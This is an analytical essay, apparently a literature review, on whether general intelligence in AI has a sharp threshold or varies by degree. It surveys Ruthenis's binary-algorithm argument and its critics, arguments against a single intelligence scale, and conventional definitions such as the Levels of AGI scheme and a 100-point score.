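A threshold is more likely if the abilities that make up general intelligence are of little use separately. Suppose there are 1,000 crafts, and learning any of them requires the same five abilities. A species with four of the abilities can learn none of the crafts, but once it gains the fifth it can learn all 1,000. If each craft instead requires only one ability, and each ability serves 200 crafts, then gaining the fifth adds only the last 200. Abilities that each serve many crafts are therefore not enough to create a threshold.

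Yudkowsky has been reluctant to explain in detail what he thinks the core consists of, which makes it hard for others to judge whether its parts work only in combination. In a conversation in late 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him how they should proceed, given that Yudkowsky thought it would be a mistake to explain his model of the chimpanzee–human difference directly. In the same conversation, Yudkowsky granted that the abilities of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, were some evidence for a rival view. He associated that view with Dario Amodei and thought it was close to the view of Paul Christiano, who expects AI to improve more gradually.

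Yudkowsky accepts that some tasks don't require the core. Anyone who can drive a blue car can drive a red one, because the two tasks involve almost the same work. But a program can play perfect tic-tac-toe and do nothing else, and programs became superhuman at Go without general intelligence, contrary to some serious predictions. The dispute is about the tasks in between. Someone who gives the core a large role will expect an AI that is superb at engineering to need little more work to become good at psychology, while someone who gives it a small role will expect each skill to be developed separately.

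### General intelligence as a binary property

Ruthenis makes a bolder claim in *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment*, which he published in May 2023. He believes that a system either is an AGI or is not, "with nothing in-between", and that an AGI works differently from every lesser system and can do far more. He says that he is not speaking for Yudkowsky, who may disagree with how he puts it. His argument has five steps:

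1. Some important abilities are all-or-nothing, as Turing completeness is.
2. Mathematics may permit only one correct way of doing certain things.
3. Human thought is universal, because people can model any mathematical object, and only memory and speed limit them.
4. Any agent that lives in a world larger than its own mind needs the same universality.
5. General intelligence is therefore one specific thing, which a mind either has or lacks.

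His example for the second step is probability theory. A few simple requirements on reasoning under uncertainty lead to the standard rules of probability and no others, and people who break those rules can end up accepting bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60 per cent chance of no rain. They should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that returns £1 if it rains, and 60p for another that returns £1 if it doesn't. They will then have spent £1.20 to receive £1, whatever the weather. Ruthenis suspects that reality constrains general intelligence in a similar way.

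The third step relies on our ability to group things. A chess player can think of a long series of moves as one strategy, and an economist can think of a crowd of traders as a market. Grouping saves memory, but it also produces new objects with their own rules. A ball behaves differently from the particles inside it, and people have learned the rules for both. Ruthenis infers that if everything in the universe has a mathematical description, people can understand all of it, using pen and paper when something is too complicated to hold in their heads. One commenter objects that conscious thought, the flexible part of the mind, can reliably follow only a few tens of steps of a program, while the more powerful unconscious part is much less flexible.

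The fourth step seems weaker. Ruthenis argues that because an agent is part of the world, its mind can't contain the whole world and must rely on summaries. On this argument, the agent can't know in advance what kinds of summary it will need, so it must be able to model anything. But a fox is also much smaller than its world, and it gets by with some grasp of hedges, hens and weather, without any chemistry. An agent needs only the concepts useful in its own surroundings, which may be a small fraction of all possible concepts. Only an agent that has to succeed everywhere needs to be able to model everything, and such an agent is general by definition.

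Ruthenis illustrates the algorithm he has in mind with tic-tac-toe. Someone who had completely forgotten the game, but was told the rules and given an hour to think, would probably easily beat a machine that moves at random. Without playing even an imaginary game, they could work out that the centre square lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and the middle of an edge on two. An animal that finds a new fruit, by contrast, has to taste it to learn whether it is good. Ruthenis thinks general intelligence lets a mind plan with a new concept before it has any experience of using it.

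Ruthenis did not think the language models of 2023 could do this. If someone tells a model that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 plus vulpnftj, the model answers 2. Ruthenis explains this as filling in a blank in a routine the model learned in training. He imagines more abstract routines above it, for solving equations, doing mathematics or discussing philosophy, each with its own blanks. On this account, a model has a huge store of routines but cannot make new ones. He concedes that a large enough store would eventually amount to full general intelligence, but suspects this is an extremely inefficient way to get there.

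The binary property belongs to an algorithm inside a mind, and minds that share the algorithm can differ in what they can do. Ruthenis imagines an AI that can rewrite any of its own mental routines, and a second AI whose only job is to delete the routine for perfect Python programming whenever the first AI creates it. The combined system has the complete algorithm but can do less than the first AI alone, so anyone comparing function sets would call it less general. Ruthenis would say the algorithm is just as general as before. A sharp line between algorithms is therefore compatible with a gradual scale of function sets.

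### Why universality alone is too cheap

If universality were enough for general intelligence, machines would have crossed the threshold long ago. The commenter cfoster0, who cited Rule 110 in reply to Ruthenis, also mentions computers with only one instruction. One such design subtracts the number in one memory cell from the number in another and stores the result in the second cell. If the result is zero or less, it jumps to a specified instruction. Otherwise it continues to the next.

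This is enough for addition. Suppose cell A contains 17, cell B contains 25 and a spare cell Z contains 0. The machine subtracts A from Z, which leaves −17 in Z. It then subtracts Z from B, which leaves the sum, 25 − (−17) = 42, in B. Finally, it subtracts Z from itself to reset Z to 0. With unlimited memory the machine is universal, yet nobody would call it generally intelligent.

Ruthenis agrees that universality is not sufficient. In his replies, he says that a mind needs a universal way of building models and a planning algorithm that can use any model it builds. He calls this planner general intelligence, and says it is all-or-nothing because it requires Turing completeness, which is itself all-or-nothing.

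This inference is doubtful, because a graded ability can depend on an all-or-nothing condition. A person must be alive to run a marathon, but living people vary in how well they run one. Similarly, a planner might make good use of a few new concepts, most of them, or nearly all. To establish that the property is binary, Ruthenis would have to show that no planner could handle some kinds of unfamiliar concept and fail at others.

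cfoster0 also points out that programmers have combined universal computers with planning for decades. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, considers every computable model of its surroundings and plans with all of them. Nothing could be more general, but AIXI itself needs unlimited computing power, and cfoster0 knows of no practical approximation that improved results as much as other advances in AI did. Ruthenis answers that a general planner pays off only when it has a detailed picture of the world and a large stock of rules of thumb to work with. For simple problems it is a waste of effort. He thinks this is why the hand-written AI programs of the last century did not achieve general intelligence, and why the small neural networks of the 1990s would have learned specialised tricks instead.

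This answer makes the theory more plausible, but it also means the threshold explains less. If a general planner is nearly useless without a lot of knowledge, then much of the difference between weak and strong minds may come from knowledge, which can grow gradually. cfoster0 compares this to programming, where a very simple machine may be universal but finding a useful program for it can still be hard.

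cfoster0 looks for a threshold in a mind's architecture, its learning algorithm and the content it has learned. Architecture has a sharp line, but cfoster0 thinks many animals and old computers are already past it. General learning algorithms also exist, but none is efficient at everything. The large change in human history was in content, because language and culture let each generation add to what earlier ones had learned. On this account, humans outdo chimpanzees without a special planning algorithm.

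Ruthenis replies that the two explanations are the same, since a species could not develop language and culture without general intelligence. cfoster0 sees no evidence that they depend on it and prefers the theory with one fewer component. The tic-tac-toe example can't settle the disagreement, because we can't explain the rules to a chimpanzee in words. If it fails to work out a strategy from them, it might lack a planner or only a language.

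Another commenter accepts that universal machines differ sharply from lesser ones, but only if memory and speed are unlimited, which they aren't in any real mind. When this commenter applies the binary distinction to actual minds, it seems that either humans may not qualify or most animals and language models do.

### Whether crossing the line would cause a jump

Ruthenis expects a system to change internally slightly before its abilities change. When the general algorithm first forms, it may have little computing power, the system may rarely use it, and older habits may override it. His example is humans, who hunted and gathered for thousands of years with brains of modern size before they built civilisations. One supporter of the Turing comparison adds that some programming languages are universal but extremely awkward to use. This commenter thinks humans are barely past the threshold,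 since it takes years to train an aeronautical engineer.

Even so, Ruthenis expects abilities to rise abruptly soon afterwards, perhaps within a few steps of a single training run. One of his reasons is an effect called grokking, in which a neural network performs poorly for a long time and then suddenly improves. In his account, training gradually builds machinery that helps little until it is complete. He also thinks that a general algorithm appearing in a large AI system would immediately have far more computing power and stored knowledge than it needed, so it would need little further development. The history of our species does not show how fast such a change would be.

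One commenter agrees that universality is binary but thinks the underlying quantities, such as the complexity and generality of what a system has learned, grow fairly steadily, and so does not expect a jump. On this view, a system becomes universal when those quantities pass some level, just as water in a slowly filling bath reaches the overflow pipe at a definite moment. In 2023, the commenter thought language models might already have become universal without anyone noticing.

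Ruthenis answers that crossing the line starts a new kind of growth. A system below the line can learn about a new field only from outside signals, such as the results of trial and error, while a system above it can keep forming new concepts from earlier ones on its own. The commenter grants that this is a feedback loop but notes that others already exist. For instance, AI helps researchers build better AI, which then gives them better help. Ruthenis's argument does not show that the new loop would be much stronger than the existing ones.

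A third participant in the discussion suggests comparing general intelligence to the sum of a geometric series. To apply the comparison to Ruthenis's chains of concepts, suppose that each new idea leads on average to *r* further ideas. One idea then produces a total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ and so on. This total never exceeds 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is less than 1, but it grows without limit if *r* is 1 or more.

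| Further ideas per idea (*r*) | Total after 10 generations | Total after 100 generations | Total with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 100 | unlimited |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | about 138,000 | unlimited |

There is a real threshold at *r* = 1, but it can't be seen in the totals after ten generations of ideas, which just rise as *r* rises. After a hundred generations, a system with *r* = 1.1 has produced nearly 14,000 times as many ideas as one with *r* = 0.9. A gradual improvement can therefore have an enormous effect if it takes a system past the threshold, and how sudden the change looks depends on how quickly one idea leads to the next. The model also assumes that good ideas never become harder to find. If they do, *r* falls as the easy ones run out, and growth may stop even after a system has crossed the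 threshold.

Ruthenis thinks an AI could make a lot of progress by thought alone, because existing data may already contain the answers to many open questions. He cites programs that predict the shapes of proteins more efficiently than any method people had worked out by hand. These programs do show that data can hold answers people have missed. But they are narrow systems that learned from protein structures laboratories had spent decades measuring, so they are not evidence that a general algorithm can do without new experiments.

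### Looking for the line in practice

When cfoster0 asked Ruthenis what he would expect to see if there were no sharp threshold, he replied that animals would have much more varied kinds of intelligence. We might watch an octopus do a series of things that benefited it and be fundamentally unable to understand how they worked. More of the universe would also be beyond our understanding. But he says people can actually work out why any animal does what it does, and have yet to find anything they cannot model.

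cfoster0 thinks that a gradual account explains this just as well. Animals and the rest of nature did baffle our ancestors, and people came to understand them over many generations, with the help of language and instruments. Another participant points out that humans could be smarter than octopuses without having reached any final level. There is also a problem with the evidence, because people may not recognise the things they are unable to understand. The output of a good cipher follows exact rules, but to anyone without the key it looks like random noise. If parts of nature were permanently beyond us, we might likewise take them for noise.

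If humans have the general algorithm, then having it doesn't make a mind all-powerful. One commenter therefore asks why the jump shouldn't end at or below human level, where researchers could study the new system and correct their mistakes. Ruthenis agrees that this could happen in principle, but he thinks older routines would still produce nearly all of a weak AGI's behaviour, so researchers would mostly be learning about those routines. They wouldn't know the system had crossed the threshold, so they would keep training it, and the general algorithm would grow stronger until the system passed human level.

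The commenter then asks how Ruthenis knows that humans are generally intelligent, if behaviour cannot distinguish a weak AGI from a very capable lesser system. Ruthenis relies partly on introspection, partly on his argument that human thought is universal, and partly on the fact that we have found no limit to what we can understand. The commenter gives more weight to the fact that humans learned to do science, and suggests that an AI's ability to do science might also serve as a test.

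Ruthenis considers one such test, in which developers train an AI on everything people knew up to some date and see whether it makes the discoveries that came later. If the test covers a short period after that date, say a year, the AI might succeed by combining existing ideas. For example, a language model trained on both physics and biology could apply a, principle from physics that a biologist may have to rediscover. If the period is long, say from 1940 to 2020, success would be convincing, but most humans would fail the test too. A suitable length should exist somewhere in between, but Ruthenis doesn't know how to find it.

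The commenter instead proposes removing a whole field from the training data, such as complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. Developers would then give the AI the problems that led people to create the field and see whether it invented the field too. They would also have to remove later work in other subjects that takes the field's ideas for granted, or the AI could reconstruct the field from that work.

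## The case against any single scale

Ruthenis and his critics disagree about whether general intelligence begins at some point on a scale from weaker minds to stronger ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea of a single scale, arguing that minds differ in so many respects that ranking them in one order requires arbitrary choices. If they are right, there is no scale on which to place a threshold, and no single quantity that measures generality.

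### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel oppose a view they call the linear model. It puts narrow AI at the bottom, human-level AGI above it, and superintelligence, which greatly exceeds people in virtually every field, at the top. People often assume this order without stating it. For instance, a forecast that intelligence will grow exponentially implies a graph of intelligence over time, which makes sense only if intelligence is one quantity.

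The philosopher Susan Schneider had already criticised part of this model. She describes chatbots as "savant systems" because they far exceed people at some tasks and fail at others that most adults find easy, such as counting. To match a normal person exactly, they would have to become worse at some things. Schneider warns that AI may catch us off guard if we expect it to become just like us before it becomes superintelligent. This warning is compatible with a single scale, since two systems can reach the same overall level with different strengths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that the scale has a well-defined maximum or well-defined intermediate levels.

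Chilson and Schwitzgebel make three complaints about "human-level" as a standard. It shifts over time, as when people stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines mastered it. It is hard to justify, because apes presumably have general intelligence too, and nobody explains why they aren't the standard. It is also vague, because it provides no way to weigh strengths against weaknesses. To remove the vagueness, someone would have to divide all mental work into types of task, give each type a weight, score a system on each and combine the scores. Such a "Model X" might rate a system's intelligence at 3.56, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel say there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

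A single scale would be easier to defend if one underlying ability produced success at all these tasks, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one does. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't clear that this has much in common with solving word puzzles. Leaving vision out of general intelligence would exclude a large part of human thought, while including it would require deciding how much it counts.

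They define general intelligence as using information to reach many different kinds of goal in many different kinds of environment. They therefore agree with the degree view that there is "no sharp break between the narrow and the general", but they think generality has a huge number of dimensions. A chess program can't find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car can't make a legal move on a chessboard held up to its camera. People can't sense electrical fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation. It would be unfair for a dolphin to judge us by these tasks, and we are just as unfair when we judge every other mind by ours.

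Chilson and Schwitzgebel call minds that work like ours "familiar" and minds that don't "strange". A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and they consider AI the strangest intelligence we have encountered. They expect it to combine superhuman skill with mistakes that few people would make, even within one field. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment that found this kind of unevenness when management consultants used AI. They did much better on some realistic tasks and worse on others that seemed similar.

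Success or failure on a single test can mislead us about a system's other abilities. Engineers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that people see no difference. Some critics conclude that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Optical illusions fool people just as reliably, but we don't take them as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a language model has the other abilities that may go with high scores in people.

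Chilson and Schwitzgebel suspect that critics who dismiss a program over one absurd error are assuming the linear model, which places intelligence on a single scale. That assumption alone would not justify the dismissal, since a strong chess player sometimes blunders. The critics must also assume that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every mind, so that failing an easy task rules out success at harder ones. Someone could reject this second assumption and still rank systems by their average success.

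### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) also rejects the human pattern of abilities as a model of generality, arguing that people can handle only a tiny share of all possible functions. The group, which includes Yann LeCun, wants researchers to replace AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI), which could learn to outdo people at any task they can do and also learn useful tasks they can't. SAI is measured by how fast it learns. A robot that has never folded a shirt but could master the job in an hour would therefore do better than one that already knows how to fold but learns nothing else.

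They expect the best systems to be specialists, because time, energy and memory are limited. Their main example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed solely to predict the shapes of proteins. They think an AI that had to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would probably do each job worse than a specialist. However, they allow an exception for a system that sends each job to a specialised part. Such a system would still be general by the function-set measure, so the argument for specialisation is about how to build a broad system as much as whether to build one.

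Goldfeder and colleagues say that a good definition of the field's goal must pass three tests:

- It must be feasible, meaning that the goal is possible at least in theory.
- It must be consistent, so that a definition that claims generality describes something really general.
- It must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress.

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they include every computable environment. Goldfeder and colleagues object that such generality isn't feasible, because a machine with finite energy would have almost none to spend on each of infinitely many tasks. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems.

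The energy argument depends on the assumption that each task needs its own effort. But anyone who learns long addition can do any of infinitely many sums, and the effort of learning it doesn't have to be divided among them. Legg and Hutter also offer a measure on which agents can score higher or lower, and such a measure can be useful even if no agent could reach the top score.

Most of the other definitions are inconsistent. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require AGI to have the versatility of a well-educated adult. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, requires it to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, but concedes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that limited generality is a contradiction in terms.

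Goldfeder and colleagues twice list OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work. In one entry, they say it fails on assessment because the list of tasks to test would never stop growing. In the other, they credit the same wording to Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at DeepMind and say it fails on consistency because valuable work is only a subset of all tasks.

No definition of AGI could pass both of the first two tests that Goldfeder and colleagues set. If "general" covers every task, they call the goal infeasible, and if it covers fewer, they call the definition inconsistent. But people use the word more loosely than this. For example, a general store doesn't stock everything, and nobody considers the name contradictory. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that their own proposal is closest to Chollet's, and their main objections to his are that he calls it general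 and uses humans as the benchmark.

### Whether the new term passes the same tests

SAI passes the consistency test on generality because Goldfeder and colleagues don't claim that it is general. But they describe its scope in two ways. In their summary, SAI can learn to exceed humans at anything *important* that we can do. Their formal definition covers any task humans can do and applies the condition of usefulness only to tasks beyond us. A careful ten-year-old never loses at tic-tac-toe, so no machine could learn to play it better. SAI is therefore impossible under the formal definition, unless playing faster counts as playing better. The summary avoids this problem because we can ignore tic-tac-toe as unimportant.

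The no-free-lunch theorem creates a similar problem. It concerns learning methods, so it applies at least as directly to a system that learns quickly as to one that already performs well. Goldfeder and colleagues can avoid it only by limiting the tasks to those that matter, but they say they have not yet precisely defined utility or how to determine a task's importance. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible standards, and leave the choice to others because they consider it largely separate from their argument.

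Measuring SAI also requires deciding how much each task matters. Suppose one system learns to fold laundry in one hour and to predict protein shapes in nine, while another needs four hours for each. If the two tasks matter equally, the second system learns faster, with an average of four hours against five. If laundry matters three times as much, the first system's average falls to three hours and it learns faster. An evaluator must also decide how well a system has to perform before it has learned a task, and whether to count hours, examples or electricity.

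Evaluators could assess SAI by measuring how fast systems learn a sample of tasks, but they could equally test OpenAI's definition on a sample of jobs. SAI is therefore no easier to assess than a definition that Goldfeder and colleagues reject. Goldfeder and colleagues also still use a single scale, even though they drop the word "general", because they want to rank systems by speed of learning.

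### Doing without the term

Toner objects to the word "AGI" and does not address the question of a scale. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The vagueness was harmless in the early 2000s, when AI systems did single jobs such as reading postcodes or filtering spam. All the ideas in the cloud were far from those systems and in the same direction, so the term pointed people the right way. Today's best systems are inside the cloud, so they meet some definitions and fall well short of others. One person may use the term for a chatbot that can operate software tools, another for AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third for a machine that works exactly like a brain.

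Toner thinks the term "AGI" stopped being useful in 2022. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, was clearly general in a way that earlier systems were not, but it was below human level in most ways. This showed that a system could be general without being human-level.

Toner finds two main uses for the term "AGI" and suggests replacements for both. Some people use it to predict that the world will change abruptly once AGI exists. She advises them to name the event that would cause the change, such as AI that does all AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its chips and energy. These could happen years apart. Other people use "AGI" to mean that AI still has a long way to go, and she suggests that they say so or speak of superintelligence. She accepts that superintelligence is also a fuzzy idea, but thinks it is still distant enough to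 indicate a direction. One reader who shared her essay on LessWrong thinks superintelligence is not far off in some fields, because models can do better with more computing time per problem.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to treating AGI as a "north-star goal", a single aim for the whole field. They think talk of AGI makes six traps worse. A shared word creates an illusion of agreement, and vague aims lead to experiments that can't fail. Researchers present choices about values as technical matters. Money or luck can decide which goals the field adopts. Researchers also exclude experts from other fields and the communities that AI will affect. The sixth trap is "generality debt", in which developers put off deciding what a system is for by promising that it will be general. A hospital that buys a "general" assistant, for example, may find that nobody has tested it on reading prescriptions.

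They recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue many at once and include more people in choosing them. They concede that a better definition of AGI might avoid the traps, but their main answer is that people want AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many goals. This is a reasonable case against organising research around generality, but not against measuring it, since researchers can measure generality without making it a goal.

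Values affect how AGI is measured. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) examines the choices behind definitions of AGI. OpenAI's definition gives weight to work that earns money. Morris and her colleagues leave out physical tasks, in effect giving them a weight of zero. They don't explain this choice, although making coffee is no harder to test than writing an essay.

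### Two systems and ten tasks each

Suppose a desk assistant and a household robot can each do ten of 14 tasks. Both can follow spoken instructions, read a label, add up a bill, plan a route, keep a calendar and identify a plant from a photograph. Only the assistant can translate a contract, write a program, draft a letter and prove a theorem, and only the robot can make coffee, fold clothes, load a dishwasher and carry a tray upstairs.

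| How the tasks count | Desk assistant | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Every task counts 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Physical tasks count 0, others 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Physical tasks count 3, others 1 | 10 | 18 |
| Shared tasks count 10, others 1 | 64 | 64 |
| Translation becomes five tasks, one per language | 14 | 10 |
| Folding becomes ten tasks, one per garment | 10 | 19 |

The six shared tasks add the same amount to both scores, so the assistant leads exactly when its four extra tasks outweigh the robot's four. If each of these eight tasks can count once or twice, there are 256 possible weightings. The assistant leads in 93, the robot leads in 93, and they tie in 70. The last two rows of the table show that equal weights don't settle the order either, because somebody still has to decide where one task ends and another begins. This is a small version of the Model X and Model Y problem.

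Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, imagines comparing agents without weights, through an election in which each environment votes for whichever of two agents earned more reward in it. He wants the result to respect any unanimous vote, and the order of any two agents to depend only on how the voters rank those two. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that, if the number of voters is finite, the only rules that always meet both conditions let one environment decide everything.

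Alexander proves that one environment is never enough to compare agents' intelligence. For any agent, another can earn the same reward in that environment by ignoring everything it observes and repeating the first agent's actions from a fixed list. With infinitely many environments, other voting rules exist, but they depend on a mathematical object that nobody can give an explicit example of. Alexander notes a possible loophole, since the environments' votes are not independent of one another, but he suspects it would be hard to use. Adding up weighted scores avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses more information than which agent did better on each task, but it brings back the problem of choosing weights.

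A degree theorist can reply that a partial ranking is still a ranking. If we add a third system that can do all 14 tasks and a fourth that can do only the six shared ones, the inclusion order ranks five of the six pairs, leaving only the assistant and the robot unranked. As long as every task has some positive weight, no choice of weights can change those five results. But if each of two systems can do something the other can't, either one can be put ahead by giving enough weight to a task only it can do. The inclusion order therefore contains exactly the comparisons on which all positive weightings agree.

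The degree theorist can rank more pairs by excluding extreme weights. Suppose people agree on the 14 tasks and that none may count more than three times as much as any other. If the assistant learns three of the four tasks that only the robot could do, the assistant can still do four tasks that the robot can't, while the robot can do only one that the assistant can't. If the lowest weight is 1, the assistant's four tasks count at least 4 in total and the robot's one counts at most 3, so the assistant is ahead on every permitted weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept comparisons of this kind when they write that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric".

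People with a particular purpose may also agree on weights. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) estimated how much six AI systems had of each of 18 mental capabilities, such as working memory. They also asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability was to their work. The systems' scores varied more between capabilities than between model families, so a single score would have hidden most of the variation. But the employees' answers converged on a core set of capabilities, which suggests that rankings for different kinds of work might often be similar. The scores are only a guide to what to try first, because they don't show whether a system has enough of any capability to do the job.

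A partial ranking is enough for some claims about AI and people. A machine that did everything better than any person would be ahead however we weighted the tasks, so superintelligence in this strict sense doesn't require a single scale. If it did only *most* things better, we would have to decide how to count tasks. "Human-level overall" depends even more on the weights, because a machine that is better than people at some tasks and worse at others reaches that level only if its strengths make up for its weaknesses.

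## Thresholds set by agreement

The legal alcohol limit for drivers is 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood in England and 50 in Scotland. Alcohol impairs driving gradually, with no sudden change at either figure, but police and courts need a line they can apply. The two countries chose different lines, and neither is mistaken about alcohol. On the convention view, "AGI" can work in the same way. People can choose a cut-off on some scale of ability because it suits a purpose, without claiming that machines change in kind when they reach it.

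A threshold set by agreement can be good or bad, though not true or false. A drink-driving limit of 1 milligram would punish people for eating a dessert made with sherry, and a ban on "drunkenness" that no instrument could measure would leave drivers unsure whether they were breaking the law. The main proposals for AGI set the threshold at a percentile of human performance, a score on a set of mental tests or a sum of money.

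### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compared nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should judge what a system can do, not how it does it. It should consider performance as well as breadth. It should require mental skills, including the ability to learn new ones, but not physical skills, though these add to a system's generality. It should count a system that *could* do the work, even if the law or public opinion prevents anyone from using it. It should use tasks that people value in real life. It should set out several stages of progress instead of a single endpoint, as the standard scale for self-driving cars does, which runs from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car never needs a driver.

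The resulting scheme has six levels of performance, each with a narrow and a general column. The examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
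| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill. To be rated Competent at writing English, a system must match the median adult who is literate and fluent in English. The same percentile is therefore much harder to reach for some skills than for others. The median is modest for adding up a bill, which nearly everyone can do, but high for reading Babylonian tablets, because the few people who can read them have mostly studied them for years.

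To qualify for a level, a general system must reach it on *most* mental tasks. Suppose there are 100 tasks. One system performs at the 50th percentile on 51 of them and fails the other 49 completely. Another performs at the 99th percentile on 50 tasks and at the 49th on the rest. The scheme would class the first as Competent AGI and the second as only Emerging AGI, although most employers would much prefer the second. Any cut-off produces some odd results close to the line, but these two systems are far apart. The scheme ranks them this way because it counts the tasks on which a system reaches a level and ignores how far the system exceeds or misses that level.

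Morris and colleagues consider Competent AGI the closest match to what most earlier writers meant by the term, and they suggest that reaching it may bring rapid social change. Here they go beyond setting a convention, because they link a level of about the 50th percentile to an effect in the world. There is reason to doubt this link, since employers may differ in the level they require. A call centre might install a machine at the 30th percentile because it is cheap, while a hospital might wait for one at the 99th. The effects would then be spread over several levels.

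### More than two kinds of breadth

The scheme has six grades of performance but only two of breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call it a valuable starting point but object that generality comes "in degrees rather than as a binary property". To forecast what effect a system will have, they argue, we need to know how narrow or how general it is. Besides a zero grade for systems that can't do anything, they propose five levels:

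- G.1: one specific task, such as a single game.
- G.2: a closely related set of tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: several domains that call on different mental abilities.
- G.4: the majority of human mental domains.
- G.5: every mental task that humans do, in all domains.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo at G.1 and a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, because driving combines several related tasks. Both would presumably count as narrow under Morris and colleagues' scheme. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later language model from Anthropic, at G.3, even though they assessed Claude with tools that let it control a web browser and other software. They record the difference between these two models on separate scales for autonomy, effect on the environment and complexity of goals.

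These levels are also cut-offs that somebody chose, and they are unevenly spaced. If there are 20 domains, G.3 covers systems that have mastered 2 to 10 of them, and G.4 covers systems that have mastered 11 to 19. A system that doubled from 4 domains to 8 would stay at G.3, but one that went from 10 to 11 would rise a level. The levels therefore give only a rough measure of breadth, though they are more informative than "narrow" and "general".

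They may be precise enough for their purpose of helping governments decide how to regulate AI agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect a specialised agent to cause trouble mainly in its own field, so rules for that field may be enough. An agent that works in many fields can carry risks from one to another, or behave unexpectedly when used in ways its makers did not foresee. The difference between G.2 and G.3 therefore matters to a transport regulator, because an agent at G.3 may also be giving medical advice.

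### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed definition, under which an AGI must at least equal a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. To measure this, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists have built from more than a century of test results. The theory underlies most of the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals. The paper takes ten domains from it, each worth 10 points, and adapts human tests for machines. A system that scores 100 is an AGI.

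| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
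| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

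Each domain score is the sum of points for narrower abilities. In reasoning, for example, deduction is worth 2 points, induction 4, understanding other people's beliefs 2, planning 1, and adapting to feedback 1. GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, understanding beliefs and planning, half marks for induction, and nothing for adaptation, for a total of 7. Vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked, account for 10 of the 30 points by which GPT-5 beat it.

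The total depends on giving every domain equal weight, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5 would score 66 per cent if general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted double, and 51 per cent if the two long-term memory domains did instead. The weights affect how close a system seems to AGI but not whether it reaches the threshold, because a system with full marks in every domain scores 100 per cent under any weighting.

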